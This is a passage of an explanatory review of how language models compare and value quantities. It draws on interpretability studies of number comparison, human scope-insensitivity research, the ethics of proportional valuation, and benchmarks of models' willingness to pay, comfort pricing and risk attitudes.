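In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a comparison that does rely on curved geometry. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface on which the model's activity for different quantities lies. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model isn't given these quantities, so it has to count the characters, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

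A linear probe recovered the character count very well (R² = 0.985), although the count lies on a twisting curve in about six dimensions rather than on a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this part of the model's activity with the average for a different count, the model changed where it put the line break.

The model compares the current count with the line width in its attention weights. An attention head scores an earlier position by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Some heads first rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score is then highest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

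A one-dimensional code could not do this. If the count and the width were each a single value, the score would be their product. With 45 characters written, a width of 50 gives 2,250 and a width of 100 gives 4,500, so the head would respond more strongly to the line with more room. The model also has to distinguish about 150 counts, and one dimension would leave little space between neighbouring ones.

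A single rotated curve is still ambiguous. One head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their combined output distinguishes all the values the model needs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's last step is much closer to what happens in Qwen. The model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions and adds them. A flat boundary then separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, this boundary scored a case that needed a line break higher than one that did not 91 per cent of the time. The model therefore uses curves to work out the remaining space and a nearly linear method to decide whether the word fits.

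To break a line correctly, the model must compute the difference between two counts almost to the character, whereas naming the larger of 60 and 10 requires only the sign of the difference. Qwen also reads its numbers directly from the prompt, while Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute its counts from token lengths. Because the models differ as well as the tasks, we can't tell from these results which of the two determines the method. Testing both models on both tasks would separate the two explanations.

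Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make the model misjudge length. The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break. In records of changes to computer code, the string @@ can also mark a place where counting should restart. When the researchers inserted @@ into ordinary text, the heads attended to it as well, and the model became less likely to break the line. Inserting @@ also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two texts was shorter. In this case, a fault in how the model measures a quantity does lead to a wrong comparison.

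### Do other models compare numbers the same way?

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models from three families use the same mechanism. They used questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and made a second version of each by swapping the numbers. They then patched one attention head at a time at the end of the prompt and measured how much of the difference between "Yes" and "No" each patch restored.

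| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 8% | 7% |

In each Qwen model, one or two heads in a middle or late layer seemed to introduce the answer. The two main directions of variation separated "Yes" cases from "No" cases just after that layer, but not just before it. Steering the output of these heads shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it. In Llama and Gemma, the cases were already at least partly separate before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the comparison over many components. In all six models, changing the first digit of either number had a noticeable effect.

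The evidence for a difference is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Llama's strongest head stands out from the next one more than Qwen2.5-7B's does, so this measure gives little reason to think Llama's comparison is more spread out. The earlier separation is better evidence, but it uses only two directions of variation, and the answer could be present in others.

The heads in the Qwen models may also move the result of an earlier comparison rather than make the comparison themselves. Hindupur and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-7B compares the numbers at the position of the second one, in layers 14 and 15. The question used by Bhardia and colleagues continues after the second number, so some head has to move the result to the end of the prompt. The strongest head in their Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18, which is late enough to do this. However, the two studies used different prompts,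 and no one has traced both steps in the same model.

The same model can answer differently depending on the text around the numbers. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always failed to pick the larger of 9.8 and 9.11 in its chat format, but always succeeded when the same question followed a plain "Q:".

### Ranking without ratios

Ranking two numbers correctly requires much less than knowing how many times larger one of them is. If f is any function that always rises with n, then f(a) is greater than f(b) exactly when a is greater than b. Suppose a model placed the number of people protected by a filter at

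f(n) = n / (n + 1,000)

Then 1,450 would be at 0.59 and 145,000 at 0.99. The model would rank these two correctly and, with enough precision, every other pair too. But if it set a price in proportion to this position, the price would rise by only 68 per cent for a hundredfold increase in people.

The result that Qwen computes in layer 15 contains even less information. It only shows which number is larger, so it is essentially the same for 60 and 10 as for 60 and 50. The sizes along v₁ and v₂ contain more. If they follow a logarithmic curve, the gap between two numbers along the same direction depends on their ratio. A later layer that sets a price could use that gap, but the comparison result does not need to include it.

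Sasaki and colleagues found two cues in models' comparisons of quantities with units: which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. Neither cue contains any amounts, but together they explained 82 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences when it compared lengths, while the logarithm of the true ratio explained 69 per cent. When the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the two cues explained 76 per cent and the true ratio 2 per cent. The cues usually agree with the right answer when one length is far larger, so the model can score well on those pairs without working out the ratio.

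Models may still represent the ratio of the two numbers. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes to predict log₂(a/b) from the model's activity at the end of a comparison question, and the probes were about as accurate as those for the size of a single number. The researchers did not test whether models use this information. A model's correct answer about which of two filters protects more people is therefore no evidence that it would use the ratio when setting the filters' prices.

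## What proportional judgement is, and when departing from it is a mistake

A judgement is proportional if multiplying the quantity at stake by some factor multiplies its judged value by the same factor. If a town should pay up to $145,000 for a water filter that protects 1,450 people, it should pay up to $14.5 million for one that protects 145,000. People who disagree about whether a valuation is mistaken often apply different standards, some much weaker than proportionality. In the table, V(n) is the value of protecting n people.

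| Standard | What it requires | Acceptable price for 145,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | V(m) is at least V(n) whenever m is larger than n | $145,000 or more |
| Responsiveness | V(m) is noticeably higher than V(n) when m is much larger | Clearly more than $145,000, perhaps $300,000 |
| Proportionality | V(kn) = k × V(n) | $14.5 million |
| Consistency | Proportionality, with the same rates of exchange in every comparison | $14.5 million, and $100 a person in every other question |

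The ordering requirement is easy to meet. A model that can only rank numbers could meet it, and so could one that gives both filters the same price. The responsiveness requirement has no sharp boundary, because someone has to decide how large a rise counts as noticeable.

Consistency requires more than proportionality because it also covers trade-offs between different goods. Suppose an adviser values protecting each person at $100 and each street tree at $50, however many there are, but would also give up ten trees to protect one person. Both prices are proportional, but they imply that protecting one person is worth two trees, while the trade implies it is worth ten. Consistency also covers chances, so a one-in-ten chance of protecting 1,000 people should be worth as much as protecting 100 for certain.

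### Scope elasticity and the bird study

Scope elasticity shows how close a valuation comes to being proportional:

scope elasticity = percentage change in value / percentage change in quantity

For large changes, a percentage depends on which end one starts from, so it is better to use logarithms:

e = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(n₂ / n₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that value is proportional to quantity, 0 means that value doesn't respond to quantity, and a negative elasticity breaks the ordering standard. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in quantity multiplies the value by 10, and at 0.1 by only 1.6. Claude Sonnet 5's votes on the water-quality tax imply an elasticity of about 0.07. If value is the logarithm of the quantity, the elasticity is 1/ln n, which falls from 0.22 at 100 people to 0.07 at a million. Someone who valued lives this way would therefore seem less sensitive to quantity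 as the numbers grew.

The standard example of a very low elasticity comes from a dispute over an oil spill. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Exxon expected officials to claim damages based on contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells. It hired a group of economists to examine the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey that asked shoppers in two malls how much they would pay for covers on waste-oil ponds, which would prevent the deaths of migrating waterfowl. Each shopper read only one of three figures for the number of deaths prevented.

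| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median answer | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Respondents | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Proportional to the first average | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |

From the smallest number to the largest, the elasticity is

ln(88 / 80) / ln(200,000 / 2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the small drop from $80 to $78 is no real evidence against ordering. The answers do fail responsiveness. Individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, and Desvousges and colleagues estimated that they would have needed at least twice as many respondents to confirm a modest rise, but they would almost certainly have detected a rise to $8,000.

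Carson (1997) defends the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so respondents who looked at the percentages would have seen little difference. When Carson left the most extreme answers out of the averages, willingness to pay rose by about $8 for each further 1% of the population saved. In another survey from the same dispute, people would pay $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area held about a tenth of the land, which makes the elasticity roughly 0.44. Carson counts more than 30 tests with separate groups of respondents and argues that careful survey design can generally avoid insensitivity.

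But Carson's test is whether people will pay more for a larger amount, because economic theory predicts only the direction of the response. A later study gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. After Carson removed the two highest answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which rise in the right order with an elasticity of about 0.11. The data can therefore support Carson's defence of the surveys and still show that people's answers are very far from proportional.

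### Psychophysical numbing and its explanations

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, apply Weber's law to the saving of lives: saving a fixed number of people seems to matter less when more are in danger. They call this psychophysical numbing. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, write it as

V(n) = X × n^b, with b between 0 and 1

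where X is the value of one life. The exponent b is the scope elasticity. An earlier experiment on how people perceive death tolls in wars found b to be 0.32. If people valued lives on that curve, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 would seem about 18 times as valuable as cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000. When the same experiment stated the casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so the numbing depends heavily on how the question is put.

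Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students to consider sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire, where it would keep about 1,500 people alive. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for a camp of 11,000 people and 4.54 for a camp of 250,000. They would have sent the plane to the small camp 93 per cent of the time and to the large one 59 per cent. They were responding to the share of the camp saved rather than the number of people saved.

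In another task, students said how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median rose from 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year to 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28 per cent who gave the same number for every disease had a median of 100. The students then ranked three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save stated. Most ranked them by lives saved, and about 16 per cent by the share of patients saved. So numbing is weaker when people see the cases together (joint evaluation) than when they see them one at a time (single evaluation), though here the second task also stated the results more plainly.

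Psychologists have several explanations, and more than one could be right. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation. A person who relies on feeling responds to whether there is a victim but hardly to how many there are, while a person who calculates responds more evenly as the number grows. The evidence for this is modest. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, lists one attempt, which found a small effect in the predicted direction and is recorded as "mixed".

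Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that an answer in dollars mostly expresses an attitude. On this account, people answer $80 to say that dead birds are bad, and they feel much the same about dead birds in all three versions of the question. Another explanation is that people find absolute numbers hard to evaluate. Dickert and colleagues point out that saving 80 per cent of those in danger is plainly good, but it's hard to say how good saving 80 people is without something to compare it with.

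Another explanation resembles the efficient-coding account of number codes. An article from the British Academy starts from the fact that most deadly events kill few people. If people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, they will be sensitive to differences between small tolls and insensitive to differences between large ones. This model also predicts that sensitivity varies between countries, depending on the disasters their people are used to.

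### The cost of a logarithmic value

A logarithmic value function is a severe form of numbing, and researchers have also fitted one to language models' choices. Suppose V(n) = log₁₀ n, and an official must choose between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 10 or 1,000.

Value of the certain option: log₁₀ 100 = 2

Value of the gamble: ½ × log₁₀ 10 + ½ × log₁₀ 1,000 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

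The two options tie, but the gamble saves an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 1,000 = 505 people. If the certain option saved 101 people, the official would choose it and give up 404 lives on average. The base of the logarithm doesn't change this.

The loss becomes nearly certain when such choices recur. An official who faced 1,000 separate choices and always chose to save 100 people for certain would save 100,000. Taking every gamble would save about 505,000, and almost certainly more than 450,000, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Judging each choice separately on a logarithmic scale therefore leads to a much worse total, even when the totals are compared on that same scale.

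Dividing up a project causes a similar problem. On this scale, a programme that saves 1,000 people is worth 3, and one that saves 100 is worth 2. If the official values ten of the smaller programmes separately and adds up the results, they are worth 20, though together they save the same number of people as the large one.

These problems come from restarting the scale for each case. A person who applied one curved scale to the total number of lives saved could rank all outcomes without contradiction. But people do seem to restart it. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) complains that people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk but value it far less when it is one of many, and calls this "profound incoherence".

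### When a departure is defensible

Each shopper in the bird study answered only one question, so none of them gave inconsistent answers. There is also no correct price for saving 2,000 birds, so an answer of $80 can't be called too high or too low. Any argument that scope neglect is an error must therefore depend on what the same people would say if they saw all the numbers, or on what they think the rule should be.

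There is some evidence of both. In an early version of the refugee experiment, 22 students compared each camp's programme with other government projects and rated the small camp's higher, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Yet they then said that saving 4,500 lives was equally good in a small or a large camp. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people in Vienna how a charity should distribute money for food in a village, and most chose an amount that rises in proportion to the number in need. In a separate question, most preferred a project that would save 102 of 115 people to one that would save 105 of 247. The study is small, and so is a difference of three lives, but they chose the wrong project by the rule they had just endorsed.

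Even so, a valuation can fall short of proportional for good reasons.

**Limited budgets and the use of money.** A household cannot raise its payment in step with the number of birds for ever, and each further dollar it gives up hurts more than the last. One of the models that Desvousges and colleagues fitted makes this exact. If the benefit m of saving the birds is proportional to their number, a household with income y will pay up to

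W = y × (1 − e^(−m))

If a household with an income of $50,000 would pay $80 for 2,000 birds, m is 0.0016. For 200,000 birds m is 0.16, and the household would pay about $7,400. This is less than the proportional $8,000 because each further dollar is harder to give up, but that doesn't explain an answer as low as $88. If the household would spend at most $500 on the environment, the formula gives close to $500 for 200,000 birds. A budget can explain the flat answers only if people's budgets were roughly the amounts they named, whichever number of birds they read about.

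**Risk aversion.** An official may reasonably want to avoid the outcome in which only 10 people survive. If a village needs 100 people to keep going, the certain option is better than its average suggests. Dickert and colleagues describe a scale on which each life counts for more once losses threaten the survival of the group. But on that scale, value rises faster than the number of lives, not more slowly. Risk aversion is also a weaker reason for someone who makes many similar choices, and it doesn't justify a flat price when both outcomes are certain.

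The benefit people care about may not grow in proportion to the quantity in the question. Someone who wants a species to survive gains little from more birds once the population is safe. In Carson's example, a survey asks what people would pay to buy a habitat to protect two of its five endangered species. Respondents may realise that the purchase would protect all five, and offer as much as if the survey had mentioned all five. People may also doubt that a very large programme will deliver what it promises. Even if value does rise in proportion, spending need not, because a well costs much the same whether it serves ten people or a hundred. None of these reasons makes the ten-thousandth person protected from contaminated water matter less than the first.

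**Ethical views.** On some theories, the value of a population is not the sum of the value of the lives in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with ten billion people whose welfare is 1. Under average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of their people, raising all of them to 2 is better than adding any number of new people at 1.5. Each new person raises the average by less than the one before, and the average can never rise above 1.5.

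These theories give less support to flat valuations than it may seem. They depart from simple addition mainly when a choice changes how many people will ever live. If the population is fixed, protecting twice as many people from the same harm raises the average by twice as much. And even when a choice adds people, Tarsney and Thomas prove that a wide range of such theories come to agree with additive ones if enough people exist whom the choice does not affect. For average utilitarianism, adding n people with welfare w to a population of Z people with average welfare z changes the average by

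n × (w − z) / (Z + n)

If Z is ten billion, adding 100,000 people changes the average 99.999 times as much as adding 1,000.

Giving priority to the worse off does not justify a flat valuation either. On that view, a gain counts for less when the person receiving it is better off, but the gains of different people still add up. The philosopher John Taurek denied that saving one life can be added to saving another, and he would toss a coin to choose between saving one person and saving fifty. His view would justify ignoring the numbers altogether, whereas a logarithmic scale still assigns more value to saving more people.

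The argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number is that each person in danger has as much to lose however many others are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues put this as "a life is a life", and hold that it applies in most circumstances. They also argue that the order of rescue should not affect its value. If the first 100 people rescued from a disaster had instead been the last 100, their rescue should have been worth just as much. A curved scale would give it a different value, although only its place in the sequence had changed.

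### Advice to someone else

A person who says what they would pay to save birds is describing their own preferences. They may care very little about birds, and they don't have to justify that. An adviser's recommendation, however, has to fit the aims of the person being advised. If a town wants to protect as many people as it can, a model that recommends nearly the same maximum price for protecting 1,450 people as for protecting 145,000 has given bad advice by the town's own standard.

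Dickert and colleagues note that departing from a proportional rule is a particular problem for public bodies, which have to justify to the public how they allocate money. The town could hardly tell the larger group that each member counted for a hundredth as much because the group was so large.

A model also advises many people. Each shopper in the bird study saw one number, but the same model may advise both the small town and the large one. Its answers form a policy, so it makes sense to compare them even though no user sees more than one. As with the thousand gambles, a bias that looks like harmless caution in one answer can add up to a large and predictable loss over many.

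The prices a model recommends need not always be proportional. If a household cares mostly about nearby water, an adviser who told it to pay in proportion to the area improved would be replacing its values with a rule. But the adviser's estimate should depart from proportionality only as far as the household's reasons justify.

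## How models respond to the size of costs, gains and risks

In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that wasted one working day a week for each affected employee. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the model's answer stopped changing once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, the answers rose. The test was informal and the model is old, but two later models have shown a similar contrast between amounts judged alone and amounts judged together.

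### Votes on a water-quality tax

Alexander and Kling used a better test, a published survey in which economists had asked households in three American river basins to vote on taxes for cleaner water. They gave the survey's text to six models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model advised a household of four and could reason freely, but had to end with a Yes or No vote.

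The policy improved water quality, rated on a six-level scale with Level 1 as the natural state. It raised every area by one level, brought every area up to at least Level 2, or brought every area up to at least Level 3. It covered the household's own watershed (the land that drains into the local river), another watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which is roughly 25 times larger and includes the home. The household would pay the tax for five years, at one of ten rates from $20 to $3,000 a year, out of an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. Each of the six models voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes.

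These votes have no correct answers, so Alexander and Kling checked whether they changed as economic theory predicts. The most basic prediction is that a higher tax should get fewer yes votes. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes on the two watersheds all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that level. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when voting on the distant watershed, but voted yes on the household's own watershed almost regardless of the tax. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra produced clear demand curves, with 0 and 8 per cent yes votes at $3,000.

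For the other tests, Alexander and Kling treated willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. Bringing every area up to Level 2 achieves everything the Level 3 policy does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. The models' votes broke this rule only once, within the range of chance. Their votes never implied a higher value for the distant watershed than for the local one, or a lower willingness to pay for a richer household. The models differed on whether the whole region was worth at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Advising a household to pay less for the region is a mistake whatever its tastes, because the region includes the watershed. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. For a household on $35,000, Sonnet 4.5's votes on one policy imply a willingness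 to pay of $1,620 for the local watershed and $919 for the whole region.

The models that voted yes at any price had earlier named upper limits. When Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest acceptable tax on a household earning $100,000, Haiku 4.5's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Both models later voted for a $3,000 tax even though the household's income was lower. A general tendency to say yes could explain this, and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested whether the order of the two options matters. The stated limits were also unstable, rising by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o when the models could reason first instead of replying with only a figure.

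Sonnet 5 and Terra also differ from people in ways that do not count against them in these tests. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations average about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, a 1 per cent rise in income raises the models' willingness to pay by 1.0 to 2.2 per cent, whereas in surveys of people the increase is usually well under 1 per cent.

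### What a region 25 times larger is worth

A model passes the test on the whole region as long as its price doesn't fall. The table shows how much the prices rise, using the curves that Alexander and Kling fitted to the votes at an income of $75,000. The scope elasticities assume that the region is exactly 25 times larger, so for one-level improvements Sonnet 5's elasticity is ln(1,463 / 1,155) / ln 25 ≈ 0.07.

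| Valuation | Improvement | Local watershed | Whole region | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One level | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | At least Level 2 | $1,808 | $1,753 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | At least Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One level | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | At least Level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
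| People | One level | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
| People | At least Level 2 | $492 | $463 | −0.02 |
| People | At least Level 3 | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

Sonnet 5's two small falls are within the margin of error. Terra's price for the Level 2 policy was above $3,000 in both places, so its elasticity can't be measured. The human comparison is approximate, because the respondents' own watersheds varied in size. Even so, the elasticities of both models and people are far below 1, and the models respond to area slightly more than people do.

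A proportional price would be unreasonable here, because the household would pay $28,875 a year, more than a third of its income. Also, most of the benefit of clean water comes from water nearby. Sonnet 5's price for the distant watershed is $462, 40 per cent of its price for the local one.

Distance is only part of the explanation. Besides the local watershed, the region contains the equivalent of 24 others. If each were worth $462, the region would be worth about $12,200, but Sonnet 5 would pay only $308 more for the whole region than for the local watershed. That is no more than it would pay for one of the others alone, although the $308 has a wide margin of error. A household could reasonably hold these values if it had set aside a limited sum for water quality, or if a second clean river to visit mattered much less than the first, but they would be hard to defend if it said it cared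 about rivers everywhere.

A government can still value the larger programme adequately when the amount each household would pay barely rises with the programme's size, because more households would pay for it. If the region has 25 times as many households as the local area and each would pay $1,463, their combined willingness to pay is about 32 times that of the local households.

The votes cannot show whether Sonnet 5 weighed any of this. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass all their tests by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. They also collected the $75,000 votes on the region a week after those on the watersheds, using undated model names, so the two sets may come from different versions of the model.

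### Prices for waiting, walking and pain

Decisions about a user's own discomfort avoid some of these complications because they involve no distant beneficiaries. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide on a user's behalf whether to accept money for an inconvenience. The table gives the reward at which each model accepted half the time.

| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
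|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Requiring too little money for a wait or a shock is a different fault from failing to require more as the wait gets longer or the shock more intense. Llama and Gemini both accepted waits of up to about five hours for roughly €1. Llama already required €0.96 for one hour, so its price barely rose when the wait became five times longer. Gemini required only €0.20 for one hour, so its price could have risen as much as fivefold. It put a very low value on the user's time, but its price may have been close to proportional to the length of the wait. For pain, Llama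 and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two-thirds of the user's limit, and their price did not rise with intensity within that range.

The prices also jump when the inconvenience reaches zero. The reward needed to accept an inconvenience should shrink to nothing as the inconvenience does. Yet every model, in at least one scenario, tended to refuse money when the inconvenience was exactly zero, in some cases turning down €1,000 for waiting no minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked the models why, their responses often described the offer as suspicious. People are wary of free money for the same reason, so the refusals may reflect how the models interpreted the offer rather than a misjudgement of its size.

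Suspicion is a less convincing explanation for the jumps at €10, €100 and €1,000. DeepSeek tended to refuse these exact rewards when deciding about waiting, as did Llama when deciding about food. A model that accepts a little under €100 but refuses €100 breaks even the ordering standard. The prompts stated each reward in euros and cents, so "100 euros and 0 cents" also differed from neighbouring offers in having zero cents, which may have mattered as much as the extra digit.

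Written reasoning removed the jump at zero in DeepSeek and GPT-4o and reduced it in Llama, Mixtral and Claude. It also greatly reduced the refusals at round rewards, though it made the boundary between acceptance and refusal noisier. Changes that should not matter also had large effects. The price Llama put on an hour's wait rose from €0.96 in English to more than €1,000 in Chinese, and Claude's fell from €11.09 to €6.74 when the user made the request in the first person.

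All six models are now old, and the most similar later study looks at a different kind of good. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between hotel rooms that differed in price and features. The models' choices generally implied higher prices for the features than people had paid. These prices fell when the models were told that the user was a student or had previously chosen cheap rooms. Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave results that made no economic sense. They often picked whichever room came first, and some of their choices implied a preference for paying more.

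Even when a model gives sensible prices, they may change with the type of question. If it gives $300 and $200 as the most a user would pay for two hotel rooms, its answers should also imply that the user would be indifferent between them if the first cost $100 more. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models for this kind of consistency on flights, apartments and hotels. The answers differed by large amounts, particularly between questions about one item and questions about two, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the inconsistency. A scope elasticity measured with one kind of question may therefore not hold for another.

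### How good a gain feels

Amounts of money make a simpler test because they need no conversion into another unit. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), ten models rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Nine had the usual further training after learning from text: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5. The tenth was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The ratings are evidence about how models put amounts on a scale, not about whether they feel anything.

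Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve of the form

rating = β × (amount)^ρ

separately to gains and losses, with a negative sign for losses. The exponent ρ works like a scope elasticity. When each amount had its own prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 in the nine further-trained models. At 0.37, a win ten times larger gets a rating 2.3 times higher, and at 0.01 it gets a rating only 2 per cent higher. A standard estimate for people is 0.88, though it comes from their choices and not their ratings.

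GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated the amounts in two other ways, either one question at a time with their earlier ratings visible or all in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg then repeated all three versions with percentage moves in a stock's price. The table gives ρ and, in brackets, how many times higher the rating becomes when the amount grows tenfold.

| What the model could see | Gambling | Stock trading |
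|---|---|---|
| One amount | about 0.16–0.20 (1.4–1.6) | 0.26–0.43 (1.8–2.7) |
| One amount and its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 (2.2–3.6) | 0.52–0.68 (3.3–4.8) |
| All amounts | 0.87–0.98 (7.4–9.5) | 0.98–0.99 (9.5–9.8) |

The same models went from nearly flat ratings to nearly proportional ones. The answer format could explain part of this change, since a model that writes forty ratings in one list may simply spread them over the scale. But the ratings also came closer to a straight line when the model answered one question at a time with its earlier ratings in view, even though the answer format stayed the same. Repeated runs of that version varied widely, from straight lines to something close to a step.

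The scale itself also limits the ratings. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £2 or less an average of about 38 out of 50, so its rating for a £12 win could be at most about a third higher. A prompt that contains only one amount also doesn't show that £12 is the largest in the experiment. A low exponent is not in itself a mistake, because a £12 win does not have to feel sixty times as good as a 20p win, but it would become one if a system used such ratings to decide how much to spend.

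In eight of the nine further-trained models, gains also got stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini rated large wins at about +50 and large losses at about −26. Llama 3.1 70B showed this skew only for amounts above about £2. People usually rate gains and losses about equally in this task, and give losses more weight when making choices. The base model had the same skew and a very low exponent of about 0.07, so later training is unlikely to be the only cause. However, the base model's results come from an earlier version of the prompts, and Marks and Vollberg treat them as preliminary. They suggest that the skew may come from written language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. When the models rated all amounts together, the skew disappeared in GPT-5-nano and reversed in Kimi.

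### Choices over larger and larger stakes

Although the models' ratings were flat, most models' choices did respond to the amounts of money. Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano usually picked the option with the higher expected value (the average payoff), accepting at least 94 per cent of the gambles that beat the sure amount on average and at most 10 per cent of those that fell short. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less consistent, accepting 73 and 83.5 per cent of the better gambles. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worse on average, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled. Most models weighted losses only slightly more than equal gains, and the models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did.

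These stakes stopped at £12. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) raised the average payoff of a gamble in steps from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times the average, and the researchers looked for the guaranteed amount that the model treated as equivalent to the gamble. The table shows roughly how far that amount fell short of the average payoff.

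| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% | within 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% | within 4% |

For Sonnet 5, the sure amount rose from about $9 to $7.6 million as the stakes rose a millionfold, an elasticity of 0.99. In the water survey, the same model's elasticity was 0.07 or less. The tasks differ in more than one way, one being that in the gamble the model compares dollars with dollars, whereas in the survey it has to put a price on an area of cleaner water.

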